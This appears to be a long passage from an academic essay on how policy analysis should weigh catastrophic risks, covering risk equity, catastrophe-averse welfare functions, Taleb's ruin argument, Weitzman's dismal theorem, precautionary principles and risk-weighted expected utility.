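It makes sense for a family to fly together and for two leaders to fly separately. If we always gave extra weight to deaths that occur together, the family would have to split up, and if we always gave them less weight, both leaders would have to take the same plane. Neither rule fits both cases because the number of deaths doesn't show who depends on whom.

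### When fairness makes disasters more likely

In his 1980 paper *Equity and Public Risk*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney found a conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk fairly. Hammerton and his colleagues published a survey in reply under the same title.

Hammitt and Treich compare two ways of distributing risk among 100 people. In the first, each person faces an independent 1% risk of death. In the second, two people face a 50% risk each and the other 98 face none. One death is expected in both cases. The second arrangement is much less fair, but it can't kill more than two people, whereas the first could in principle kill all 100. A catastrophe-averse official would therefore choose the second, and would prefer even more an arrangement in which one person, picked in advance, was certain to die.

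The variance of the death toll shows why this happens. If person i has an independent risk pᵢ, the variance is

Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σpᵢ − Σpᵢ².

The first sum on the right is the expected number of deaths, which stays fixed. The sum of squares is smallest when all the risks are equal, so making independent risks more equal always increases the variance. In the example, the variance is 0.99 when 100 people share the risk, 0.5 when two do, and zero when one person is certain to die. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that equalising independent risks also makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic in the stricter sense of a mean-preserving spread.

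In practice, this conflict is usually tiny. If the deaths are independent, spreading one expected death over 10,000 people instead of 1,000 raises the variance in the number of deaths from 0.999 to 0.9999. Correlation between deaths, which Keeney's result leaves out, matters far more. If the same risk came from a single explosion that would kill all 1,000 people, the variance would be 999.

When risks are correlated, fairness and avoiding catastrophes no longer always conflict. Bernard and colleagues consider two people with independent risks of 50% and 25%, and a policy that gives each a risk of 37.5%. The policy's effect on the chance that both die depends on whether they would die in the same circumstances.

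| Situation | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, independent risks | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal, independent risks | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Equal risks, always the same fate | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Equal risks, never dying together | 25% | 75% | 0% |

They proved that equalising the two risks makes the result more catastrophic if the correlation stays the same or rises, and less catastrophic if it falls far enough. In their example, a better navigation system for cars could bring bad drivers' risks closer to good drivers', but it might also contain a software fault that made all the cars crash on the same day. Conversely, a government could replace a large chemical store beside one town with small stores beside ten. More people would share the risk, but no single explosion could kill as many.

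### Two people and a coin

Rheinberger and Treich compare ethical rules using an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a coin toss decides which of two people live. The labels here are added for convenience.

| Case | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Lottery | Only the first person lives | Only the second person lives |
| Named victim | Only the first person lives | Only the first person lives |

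One death is expected in each case. If cost-benefit analysis uses the same value for every life, removing any of these risks has the same $8 million benefit.

A social welfare function is a formula that ranks situations by combining each person's wellbeing. Let living count as 1 and dying as 0. A utilitarian adds up everyone's expected wellbeing and gets a total of 1 in all three cases.

Prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for example by taking the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding. If they apply the square root to people's chances before the toss, the shared fate and the lottery both score √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while the named victim's case scores √1 + √0 = 1. If they apply it to the outcomes after the toss, all three cases score 1.

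In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) instead values each outcome at the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, an outcome in which one person lives and one dies is worth ((√1 + √0)/2)² = 0.25. He then averages these values over the coin toss.

The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a formula that can be catastrophe-averse. For two people with wellbeing u₁ and u₂, it is

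(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)].

A positive ε makes the score catastrophe-averse. If ε is 0.5, the score is 1.5 when both people live, 1 when one lives and 0 when neither does.

| Rule | Shared fate | Lottery | Named victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, before the toss | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, after the toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
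| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Only Bommier and Zuber's rule is catastrophe-averse here, and it treats a fair lottery as no better than sending a named person to their death. Fleurbaey's rule favours the shared fate because it is the only case in which the two people always end up equally well off. Someone who wants to give everyone a fair chance and also avoid joint deaths would rank the lottery above every other option, but none of these rules does.

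### What a catastrophe-averse rule gives up

Under the Pareto principle, applied to prospects, a government should choose the option that gives everyone better chances. Catastrophe aversion can conflict with this principle. Suppose that in the shared-fate case both people survive with a probability of 60% rather than 50%. With ε at 0.5, the case scores 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, below the lottery's 1. An official following the rule would choose the lottery, although it gives each person a higher risk of death. The scores would be equal if the shared fate offered a two-thirds chance of survival. With a smaller ε, the rule can still favor the option that is riskier for everyone, but only when the difference in risk is smaller.

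Fleurbaey thinks we can sometimes reject the Pareto principle for prospects. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 2 units of wellbeing for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other nothing. Both may be indifferent beforehand, but only because they don't know which of them will lose. Everyone knows that one of them will, so Fleurbaey sides with the eventual loser and prefers equal shares.

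This is a good argument against some gambles, but it doesn't support catastrophe aversion. When everyone shares the same fate, no one loses so that another can gain, and Fleurbaey says policy should then follow what they all want. Bommier and Zuber's rule can violate this. With ε at 0.5, it gives a certain wellbeing of 0.45 for both people a score of about 0.80, and a shared 50% chance of 1 a score of about 0.75, though both people would have higher expected wellbeing with the gamble. Fleurbaey suspects that giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe seems attractive only because a disaster for one generation could prevent later ones from existing. If so, the calculation should include those later generations directly.

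Any rule that gives weight to bunching must also give up some separability, the idea that people whom a policy doesn't affect shouldn't influence how we judge it. Moving from the shared fate to the lottery doesn't change the first person's outcomes. The second person's chance of death also stays at 50%, but they now die when the first person lives. A rule that considers each person separately therefore treats the two cases the same.

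This can make a decision depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose Ann must choose between a guaranteed wellbeing of 2 and an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2, and Bob's wellbeing will be the same either way. Under Fleurbaey's rule with square roots, Ann should refuse the gamble if Bob's wellbeing is 2 and accept it if his is 0, even if Bob died centuries ago. Bommier and Zuber's formula avoids this problem because a person whose wellbeing is certain multiplies the product by the same factor in every option.

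These costs are hard to accept when the only benefit is that people die separately rather than together. They would be easier to accept if separating the deaths made somebody better off, most obviously the survivors.

### Counting the further harm directly

Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, observes that the dominant methods of valuing a life count its value to the person who would lose it but not the effects of the death on other people. In a large disaster, those effects can grow faster than the number of deaths.

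For example, suppose 5% of badly injured people die if a hospital treats them and 30% die if it can't. Ten separate accidents with 30 injured people each would cause 15 deaths if the hospital could treat everyone. If one accident injured 300 people and the hospital had room for only 100, then 5 of the treated patients and 60 of the others would die, for a total of 65. An analyst can count the 50 extra deaths at the ordinary $8 million each, without claiming that deaths are worse when they occur together.

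Other losses depend on who dies. An earthquake that kills 1,000 people in a city of ten million leaves the city's schools, courts and traditions in place, but one that kills the last 1,000 speakers of a language also ends the language. Survivors also depend on outside help. A country can rebuild one ruined town, but if every town is in ruins, none can help the others.

Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, lists several ways deaths can be bunched, including by time and place, by cause, by social group and by state of the world. The formal definition of a more catastrophic risk considers only the last of these. By that definition, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a food additive will cause 50,000 fatal cancers across a continent over 40 years is as catastrophic as a 1-in-1,000 chance that an earthquake will kill 50,000 people in one city overnight. The cancers would add about 1,250 deaths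 a year and probably overwhelm no hospital, while the earthquake could leave a city unable to function. A formula that uses only the number of deaths would not reflect this difference.

Some harms beyond the deaths themselves are smaller when people die together. If a flood kills all 500 people in a village, it leaves fewer bereaved parents and children than 500 deaths in 500 different families. Counting these harms directly can therefore lower a disaster's weight as well as raise it.

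### Accidents as signals

An accident can also do harm by signalling future trouble. Even one that does little direct damage can have immense consequences if people conclude that more and worse accidents are likely. Slovic and colleagues therefore argued that analysts should stop modelling the harm of an accident as N^α, where N is the number of deaths, or as any other function of N alone.

The standard example is Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where one of two nuclear reactors partly melted down in March 1979. Nobody died, and official studies found radiation doses too low to cause detectable illness. But the clean-up cost about $1 billion, the undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985, and regulators imposed stricter rules on the American nuclear industry. At $8 million per death, the clean-up alone was equivalent to 125 deaths. Under N^α, the harm is zero for any positive α, because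 N, the number of deaths, was zero.

Slovic and colleagues wanted analysts to model in detail the events that an accident would probably set off. This is much harder than choosing an exponent because analysts must predict how voters, regulators and companies will react. Still, Three Mile Island shows that a calculation using an exponent can be precise while leaving out nearly all the harm.

However, some of the spending that follows a signal prevents larger losses. Suppose an accident reveals a real fault, and companies spend $1 billion on repairs that prevent $1.5 billion of future losses. An analyst who counts the $1 billion as damage from the accident should also count the savings. If people instead overreact and close safe plants, the cost is a loss. A government should count it, but explaining the risk better might be cheaper than preventing every small accident.

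Signals aren't a reason to give large accidents extra weight in general either. Passengers may learn little from a train crash that kills 50 people, while a minor leak at a new kind of plant may change how people view the technology.

### How much extra weight does this justify?

For ordinary accidents, harm beyond the deaths themselves can't justify the heaviest weights proposed. Squaring the number of deaths makes an accident that kills 100 people count 100 times as much as the deaths alone. At $8 million per death, the further harm would have to be about $79 billion to justify that. A train crash or a factory fire seems unlikely to cause that much.

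Lathrop describes a political decision that further harm alone also doesn't seem to justify. A company wanted to build a liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. Its risk analysis found the site very safe but included an extremely unlikely accident that could kill up to 70,000 people. Political concern about that number led to a requirement for a remote site.

If the chance of this accident was one in ten million a year, the expected loss was 0.007 deaths a year, or $56,000. Destroying a city would do much harm beyond the deaths, but even if that made the disaster ten times as bad, the expected loss would be only $560,000 a year. Uncertainty about the probability could matter more. If the true chance was one in 100,000, the deaths alone would justify spending $5.6 million a year.

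In the largest disasters, further harm is limited in a different way, because fewer people are left to suffer it. Sunstein's remote problem would kill 200 million Americans out of about 300 million. If the survivors' lives became half as good, that might be as bad as another 50 million deaths, which would raise the total by a quarter. Even if surviving were as bad as dying, the total harm to people then living in the United States would be only 1.5 times the harm of the 200 million deaths. Because the expected deaths are equal, any further harm is enough to rank the remote problem above a certain loss of 200 people. But a much larger weight would have to come from harm to other countries, the loss of later generations, or the value of a civilisation apart from the people in it.

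### Where double counting threatens

An analyst who adds a disaster's further harm to the value of the deaths can easily count the same loss twice. The amount people will pay for safety already reflects, among other things, the earnings they would lose by dying. If a disaster kills a tenth of a country's workers and output falls by 15%, the dead would have produced roughly ten of those percentage points, so only the other five are an additional loss to the survivors. Hammitt and Treich's model of what people will pay also includes the value of leaving money to heirs, so the figure may already include some of the family's financial loss.

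Fear can also be counted twice. Rheinberger and Treich explain that Posner used a high value of $28 million per life to reflect the horror of extinction. Anyone who took his figure and then applied a separate weight for catastrophes would count that horror again. Surveys that ask what people would pay to prevent a particular disaster carry the same risk, because respondents may already have imagined the closed hospitals and empty schools.

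No standard method prevents these mistakes. *Valuing Human Impact of Natural Disasters*, a 2022 review, found 27 relevant studies among 2,121 articles and reported no consensus on how to value lives lost in disasters. If a regulator uses a steep criterion line because large accidents disrupt society, it shouldn't add the cost of that disruption again when it compares the remaining options.

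## Can a possible loss be so large that costs and benefits should not be weighed?

Even the heaviest weight that regulators give a large accident is finite, so a big enough benefit can outweigh the accident. In 2014 Taleb and colleagues argued that no benefit can outweigh the worst harms. They call their rule a "non-naive" precautionary principle because they apply it only to harm that could spread through the whole world and never end.

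### The argument from ruin

The argument has five steps.

1. Some harm is systemic, so one mistake can affect everyone.
2. Some systemic harm is also permanent, such as the extinction of humanity.
3. The size of a harm is the amount of destruction added up over all the time it lasts. Permanent harm lasts forever, so it is infinite.
4. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, while the benefits of an action are finite. No benefit can therefore justify the risk.
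5. Evidence of ruin would come too late to be useful. People who propose a risky action must therefore show that it is almost certainly safe, and its opponents don't have to show that it is dangerous.

Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops fail this test. The plants can cross with wild relatives, which makes their spread irreversible, and they already made up almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States in 2014. In traditional breeding, they argue, farmers change plants slowly and a harmful variety dies out locally, whereas engineers can put an untested combination of genes into the whole food supply within a few years. They exempt vaccines, and also small-scale nuclear power, whose dangers they consider regional and well studied.

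In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009), an economist who took catastrophes very seriously, had already given a reason to worry less about these crops. He argued that countless combinations of genes have arisen over millions of years and few have survived, so a plant designed for traits that people want is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. This is a decent answer to the fear that the crops will spread uncontrollably, but it doesn't address whether they could harm the people who eat them.

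Conventional crops can also fail this test. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most of it shared a trait that breeders had introduced without genetic engineering. If wide planting and untested genes are the problem, the principle should cover many conventional varieties too.

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated difference in health risk between the genetically modified crops on sale and conventional ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that the modified crops had caused environmental problems, although weeds and insects had evolved resistance, which was a serious problem for farmers. These findings are good evidence against common or fast-acting harm, but they can't meet the standard of near-certainty. Farmers have grown these crops commercially for about 30 years, and if the yearly risk of a global disaster were one in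 1,000, there would still be a 97% chance of seeing none in that time.

### What infinity does to a decision

The weakest step in the argument is treating permanent harm as infinite harm. If every permanent harm is infinite, so is the loss of one obscure beetle species. Permanent gains would also be infinite, including the eradication of smallpox, which benefits every later generation, yet Taleb and colleagues treat gains as necessarily finite. Like Parfit, they think extinction is especially bad because it ends the future, but a future of limited length has finite value.

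Doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin, since a society that refuses a technology might need it against a new disease or a failing harvest. If the loss from ruin were infinite, action and inaction would both have an infinite expected loss, and nobody could rank them by expected loss. Even cutting the chance of extinction from 50% to one in a trillion would not count as an improvement.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived billions of years of natural variation. But that record is evidence only that these risks are small. They still count if every probability above zero counts, so ignoring them requires someone to decide how small a probability must be before it can be ignored.

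The table compares three imaginary plans using finite values. The last two columns show the lives each plan would save minus the expected loss from ruin.

| Plan | Chance of ruin | Lives saved | Net lives if ruin costs 8 billion | Net lives if ruin costs 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 in a million | 0 | −16,000 | −200 million |
| Careful programme | 3 in a million | 1 million | 976,000 | −299 million |
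| Reckless programme | 1 in 100 | 2 million | −78 million | About −1 trillion |

An infinite loss makes all three plans equally bad. With finite losses, the reckless programme is always worst, and the choice between the other two depends on how many future lives could be lost. The careful programme saves a million lives but adds a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, so it is worthwhile if ruin would mean losing fewer than a trillion lives.

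Another possible rule is to minimise the probability of ruin and consider everything else only to break ties. This rule can at least rank the plans, and here it favours doing nothing. But it would require giving up a million lives to reduce the risk of ruin from 2 in a million to 1.999 in a million. A limit on total ruin risk would be more sensible, though choosing the limit requires someone to weigh safety against what is given up for it.

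The most defensible version of the rule treats ruin as a very large but finite loss. It keeps much of what Taleb and colleagues wanted, because it can still justify demanding near-certain safety. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, a project that would save a million people is worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-100-million chance of ruin. Anyone applying the rule still has to count the risk of doing nothing, and the rule remains open to the charge of fanaticism, which is letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override any likely, moderate one.

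### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman reached an infinite result without assuming that any harm lasts forever. His "dismal theorem" concerns consumption, the goods and services people use. Let consumption be 1 today and C in about two centuries, after subtracting climate damage. Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one guaranteed extra unit of consumption then.

1. With a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion, η, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), so it matters more to people who have less. If η is 2, a society with a hundredth of today's consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as much.
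2. Let y be the logarithm of C. If y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, disastrously low values are so improbable that they add little to the average, and an extra unit has a finite expected value.
3. In reality nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and a wider spread than expected always remains possible. Averaging over the possible bell curves produces a distribution with fatter tails (Student's t), in which the probability of an extreme y falls only as a power of its size.
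4. The value of an extra unit is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the expected value is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

The next table illustrates the fourth step with η = 2. It multiplies the value of an extra unit by the relative probability of each outcome, first for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and then for a tail that falls as |y|^(−10).

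| y | Consumption compared with today | Contribution with a bell curve | Contribution with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/22,000 | 9 × 10^(−14) | 0.05 |
| −20 | 1/485 million | 3 × 10^(−70) | 23,000 |
| −30 | 1/11 trillion | 4 × 10^(−170) | 190 billion |

The infinity comes from very strange outcomes. Someone who now consumes $10,000 worth of goods a year would consume 45 cents' worth in the first row, and would die long before consumption fell to the level in the second. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. He derives it from λ, which is like the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation. It measures how much consumption society would give up per unit of reduction in the probability of its own end. The formal theorem is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as λ does.

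For any particular λ, the answer is finite. If η is 2 and the chance of the catastrophe is q, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is

λq/(1 + λq).

With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, that is 33% if λ is 100, which is roughly the value of λ that studies of individual lives suggest. It is 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Replacing the infinity with a finite number doesn't settle the policy, because nobody knows the right λ for a civilisation.

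Climate change was Weitzman's main example because almost no data exist on extreme warming. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C was about one in 70 under the fat-tailed distribution and about one in 1.4 million under the thin-tailed one. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its very likely range to 2–5°C, so a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C now looks high. The new range still gives little information about how fast the probabilities fall beyond it.

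### Does an infinite value require unlimited spending?

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected in 2009 that the theorem concerns only the first tiny transfer to the future (explained in Millner 2013, *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*). Suppose future consumption will be 2 with a probability of 99.9% and zero otherwise. With η at 2 and no discounting, the first tiny amount set aside for the future is infinitely valuable. But that amount guarantees that future consumption will be above zero, so further amounts are worth less. The best amount to set aside is only about 3.5% of today's consumption.

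Millner replies that this assumes the transfer will arrive for certain. Cutting emissions may make extreme warming less likely without ruling it out. If the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−g), and consumption falls as T^(−γ), then expected utility is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

In one well-known model of climate feedbacks, g is 2, and in a standard model of climate damage, γ is 2. With these values, expected utility is infinitely bad once η reaches 1.5. If no affordable policy makes the tail thinner, expected utility is infinitely bad under every policy short of spending everything. Millner's reply answers Horowitz and Lange's objection to the theorem, but it also brings back the problem of ranking options that are all infinitely bad.

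Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, had noticed that the original theorem contains no policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, their harm would be the same under every policy and would drop out of the comparison. He also doubted that the tail was fat enough for expected utility to be infinitely bad. He studied falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Most of his estimates of the tail exponent were between 3.7 and 4.5, although the few falls of more than 70% gave about 2.4. Even with an exponent of 3, expected utility is infinitely bad only if the coefficient of risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

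That margin offers limited reassurance because the quantity in Weitzman's theorem, the expected value of an extra unit, already becomes infinite at a coefficient of 3. The data also come from countries that could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be true in a global collapse.

Nordhaus's best objection is to the utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1. Suppose an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this function, society should pay even if the probability of that loss were 10^(−1,000,000). Hardly anyone would accept this. The conclusion follows from an assumption about values, not a finding about the climate.

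Robert Pindyck similarly argued in 2011 that if the value of an extra unit of consumption is limited, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. This can happen with Weitzman's own figures. For greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 29% under the thin-tailed distribution and 25% under the fat-tailed one. For at least 10°C, the chances are 0.1% and 3.2%. If harm occurred only at these two thresholds, and 10°C were less than about 2.3 times as bad as 5°C, expected harm would be higher under the thin-tailed distribution.

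Millner agrees that the theorem's weakness is its utility function, but he thinks that even with a different one, somebody would still have to decide how bad the end of a civilisation would be. Even if there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be for each person, there may be none for a society that adds up everyone's utility, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

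Weitzman was not very attached to the infinity. He writes that he cares far more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form. He worries that standard models make catastrophe look harmless. In one such model, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. If that happened after 200 years of 2% annual growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, about the same as if growth had been 1.9% a year without the warming. He acknowledges that the model's designers never meant its formula to be used for such high temperatures.

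The criticism does not refute this more modest claim. An estimate that ignores the tail can be badly wrong, and one that includes it may depend mostly on numbers nobody can measure. Analysts therefore have reason to show how their advice changes with those numbers, while still counting costs. Weitzman himself asks whether his "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress if people took it too literally.

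### Rules for acting without good probabilities

Governments adopted precautionary rules long before this debate, and most of these rules are much weaker than the argument from ruin. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes two standard versions, which appear in the table with some alternatives.

| Rule | What it asks for | How costs count |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Don't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage | Measures must be cost-effective |
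| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Take precautions against threats to health or the environment before science has fully established the cause | It doesn't mention them |
| Taleb and colleagues, 2014 | Forbid actions that might cause global ruin unless they are almost certainly safe | They don't count once ruin is possible |
| Maximin | Choose the option with the best worst case | Only through the worst case |
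| Sunstein's rule for catastrophic harm | Give special attention to the worst cases, and sometimes pay extra to insure against them | Officials compare them with the danger |

The Rio wording is easy to accept because it rules out only one bad excuse. An official can't use it to decide how much to spend. Maximin does give definite answers, but it ignores probability. Suppose a flood wall costs 60 and would prevent a loss of 100. The worst case is a loss of 60 with the wall and 100 without it, so an official who follows maximin would build it even if the chance of a flood were one in a billion.

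Under a related rule, minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the town builds the wall and no flood comes, it regrets the 60 it spent. If it doesn't build and a flood comes, it regrets losing 40 more than the wall would have cost. Under this rule, the town therefore doesn't build the wall, even if a flood is almost certain. Either rule might be defensible when nobody has any idea of the probabilities, but officials usually know at least whether a danger is likely or remote. Maximin also gives no basis for choosing between options if all of them could end in extinction.

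Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, calls the strongest versions of the precautionary principle incoherent. Precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against creating any risk forbids both the action and the precaution. For example, a ban on nuclear power might lead to more air pollution from coal. Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This is a fair answer when only one option threatens everybody, since coal smoke kills people but does not cause extinction, but it fails if the ban could also contribute to a global catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues also prefer precautions that remove the source of the danger to those that add something new. However, removing a technology can take away a defence.

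In a 2007 article, Sunstein proposed a precautionary principle limited to catastrophic harm. It is meant to correct for people's neglect of improbable disasters and for politicians' tendency to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. It can also allow some extra spending as insurance when probabilities are unknown. This principle is close to treating ruin as a large but finite loss.

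### Is precaution logically inconsistent?

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that a version of the precautionary principle contradicts three other requirements for rational choice. Under this version, people should choose one action over another if it is sufficiently less likely to cause a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and their probabilities are not negligible. Two of the other requirements are familiar. Preferences must form a consistent ranking, and nobody should prefer an action that never turns out better than its alternative and sometimes turns out worse.

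His third requirement, the Archimedean condition, allows trade-offs. If an action becomes more likely to produce a mediocre result instead of a good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects its premises. One of his objections is that Peterson's precautionary rule is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each action. For example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant might have to choose between two methods. The first kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10%. The second kills them in six different scenarios, each with a probability of 4%. Peterson's rule favors the second method because 4% is less than 10%. No supporter of precaution would want the team to choose it, since its total risk is 24%.

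He also argues that the theorem requires people to know all the possible outcomes in advance, while supporters of precaution often invoke it because people don't know them all. His other objection is that the Archimedean condition simply rules out the belief behind strong precaution, that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset.

Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the theorem's logic. Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. The repair example seems to refute Peterson's formulation. But to defend strong precaution, its supporters have to refuse trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal outcomes. People make such trade-offs whenever they drive to a cinema, and it is hard to see why a society could never make them, whatever the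 probabilities.

### When there are several catastrophes

A society that refuses to weigh costs will also run out of money, since it faces more than one possible catastrophe. By Weitzman's formula, with λ at 1,000, removing a 0.5% chance of catastrophe is worth 83% of consumption. Removing two such dangers is worth about 91%, since a society can't give up 166% of its consumption.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that the problem remains when every project seems affordable and worthwhile by itself. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption both today and at that date. Society has a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 and doesn't discount the future.

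If society faced only one of the two catastrophes, it would give up at most 33% of its consumption to avert it. If it faced both, it would give up as much as 40% to avert one, because people who are about to become poorer have more need of what they can save. Averting either one alone is therefore worth its cost of 35%. But averting both is worth only 60%, and total welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so the best plan is to avert one and accept the other. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and a second sacrifice of the same share would hurt them more than it is worth.

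For small projects, such as a dam that protects one valley, this effect is negligible and the ordinary test works. For large projects, even dealing with the worst danger first can be a mistake. Suppose one catastrophe would destroy 75% of future consumption and costs 62% to avert, while two smaller ones would each destroy half and cost a third to avert. The same method gives these results.

| Catastrophes averted | Welfare |
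|---|---|
| None | −17.0 |
| One smaller | −13.5 |
| The largest | −13.2 |
| The largest and one smaller | −11.8 |
| All three | −11.8 |
| Both smaller | −11.3 |

If society can avert only one of the three catastrophes, it should choose the largest. Averting all three is better than that, but the best plan is to avert only the two smaller ones. A government that first decided to avert the largest and then considered the others would never find that plan.

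## Can a theory of rational choice give catastrophes extra weight?

Weitzman, Nordhaus, and Martin and Pindyck disagree about much, but they all calculate expected utility. In their work, a catastrophe can count for more only if its outcome is worse. Some philosophers would instead give its probability more weight, and others would ignore very small probabilities.

### Two ways to add weight

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a million people will die. The expected toll is one death, but an official might think this risk matters more than one certain death.

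The official can give the outcome more weight, for example by treating N deaths together as N^1.2 times as bad as one. A million deaths are then as bad as 15.8 million single deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk of them is 15.8 times as bad as one certain death. Alternatively, the official can count the million deaths as a million and replace the probability p with p^0.8, which also gives 15.8. For a million deaths, the two formulas give different results only when the probability changes.

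| Chance of a million deaths | Outcome counts for more: p × N^1.2 | Probability counts for more: p^0.8 × N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 1 in 2 million | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.6 | 2.5 |

As Momal pointed out, under expected utility, halving the probability of an outcome always halves the risk. The middle column follows this rule, but the last column does not. No utility function can produce the last column, because the outcome is the same in every row.

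### Why use expected utility at all?

A common defence of maximising expected value is that it will very probably turn out best over many similar gambles. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that this depends on which gambles people will face.

The argument can count against preventing a catastrophe that can happen at most once. Suppose a small annual payment would remove a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction. Over a century, a society that never pays has a 99.99% chance of ending up better off than one that always does. If the reason to maximise expected utility is that doing so will almost certainly work out best, the same reason counts against paying, however bad extinction would be. Facing many different risks of extinction wouldn't solve this problem, because the first one to happen would end the series.

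A better defence starts from four requirements on preferences.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, a person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
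- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) ranks gambles as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The proof doesn't assume that gambles are repeated, so it also applies to events that happen only once.

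Gustafsson (2022) defends each requirement with a money pump, a series of trades that each appeal to a person but together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who prefers C to A, B to C and A to B will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small fee to get A back.

The four requirements say very little about the utility function, so they allow extra weight for catastrophes without requiring it.

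### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The gamble has a higher expected number of new species, and so more expected pleasure, but the safe choice seems reasonable. A defender of expected utility could reply that her utility need not be proportional to her pleasure. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks instead that the birdwatcher values each bird equally but also cares about how the good and bad possibilities are spread.

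Buchak's theory, which she published as a book in 2013, has a separate place for that attitude. As Buchak explains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, it combines utilities and probabilities with a risk function r. If a gamble's outcomes have utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, its risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

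The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the birdwatcher's gamble is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25 birds, so she takes the 49.

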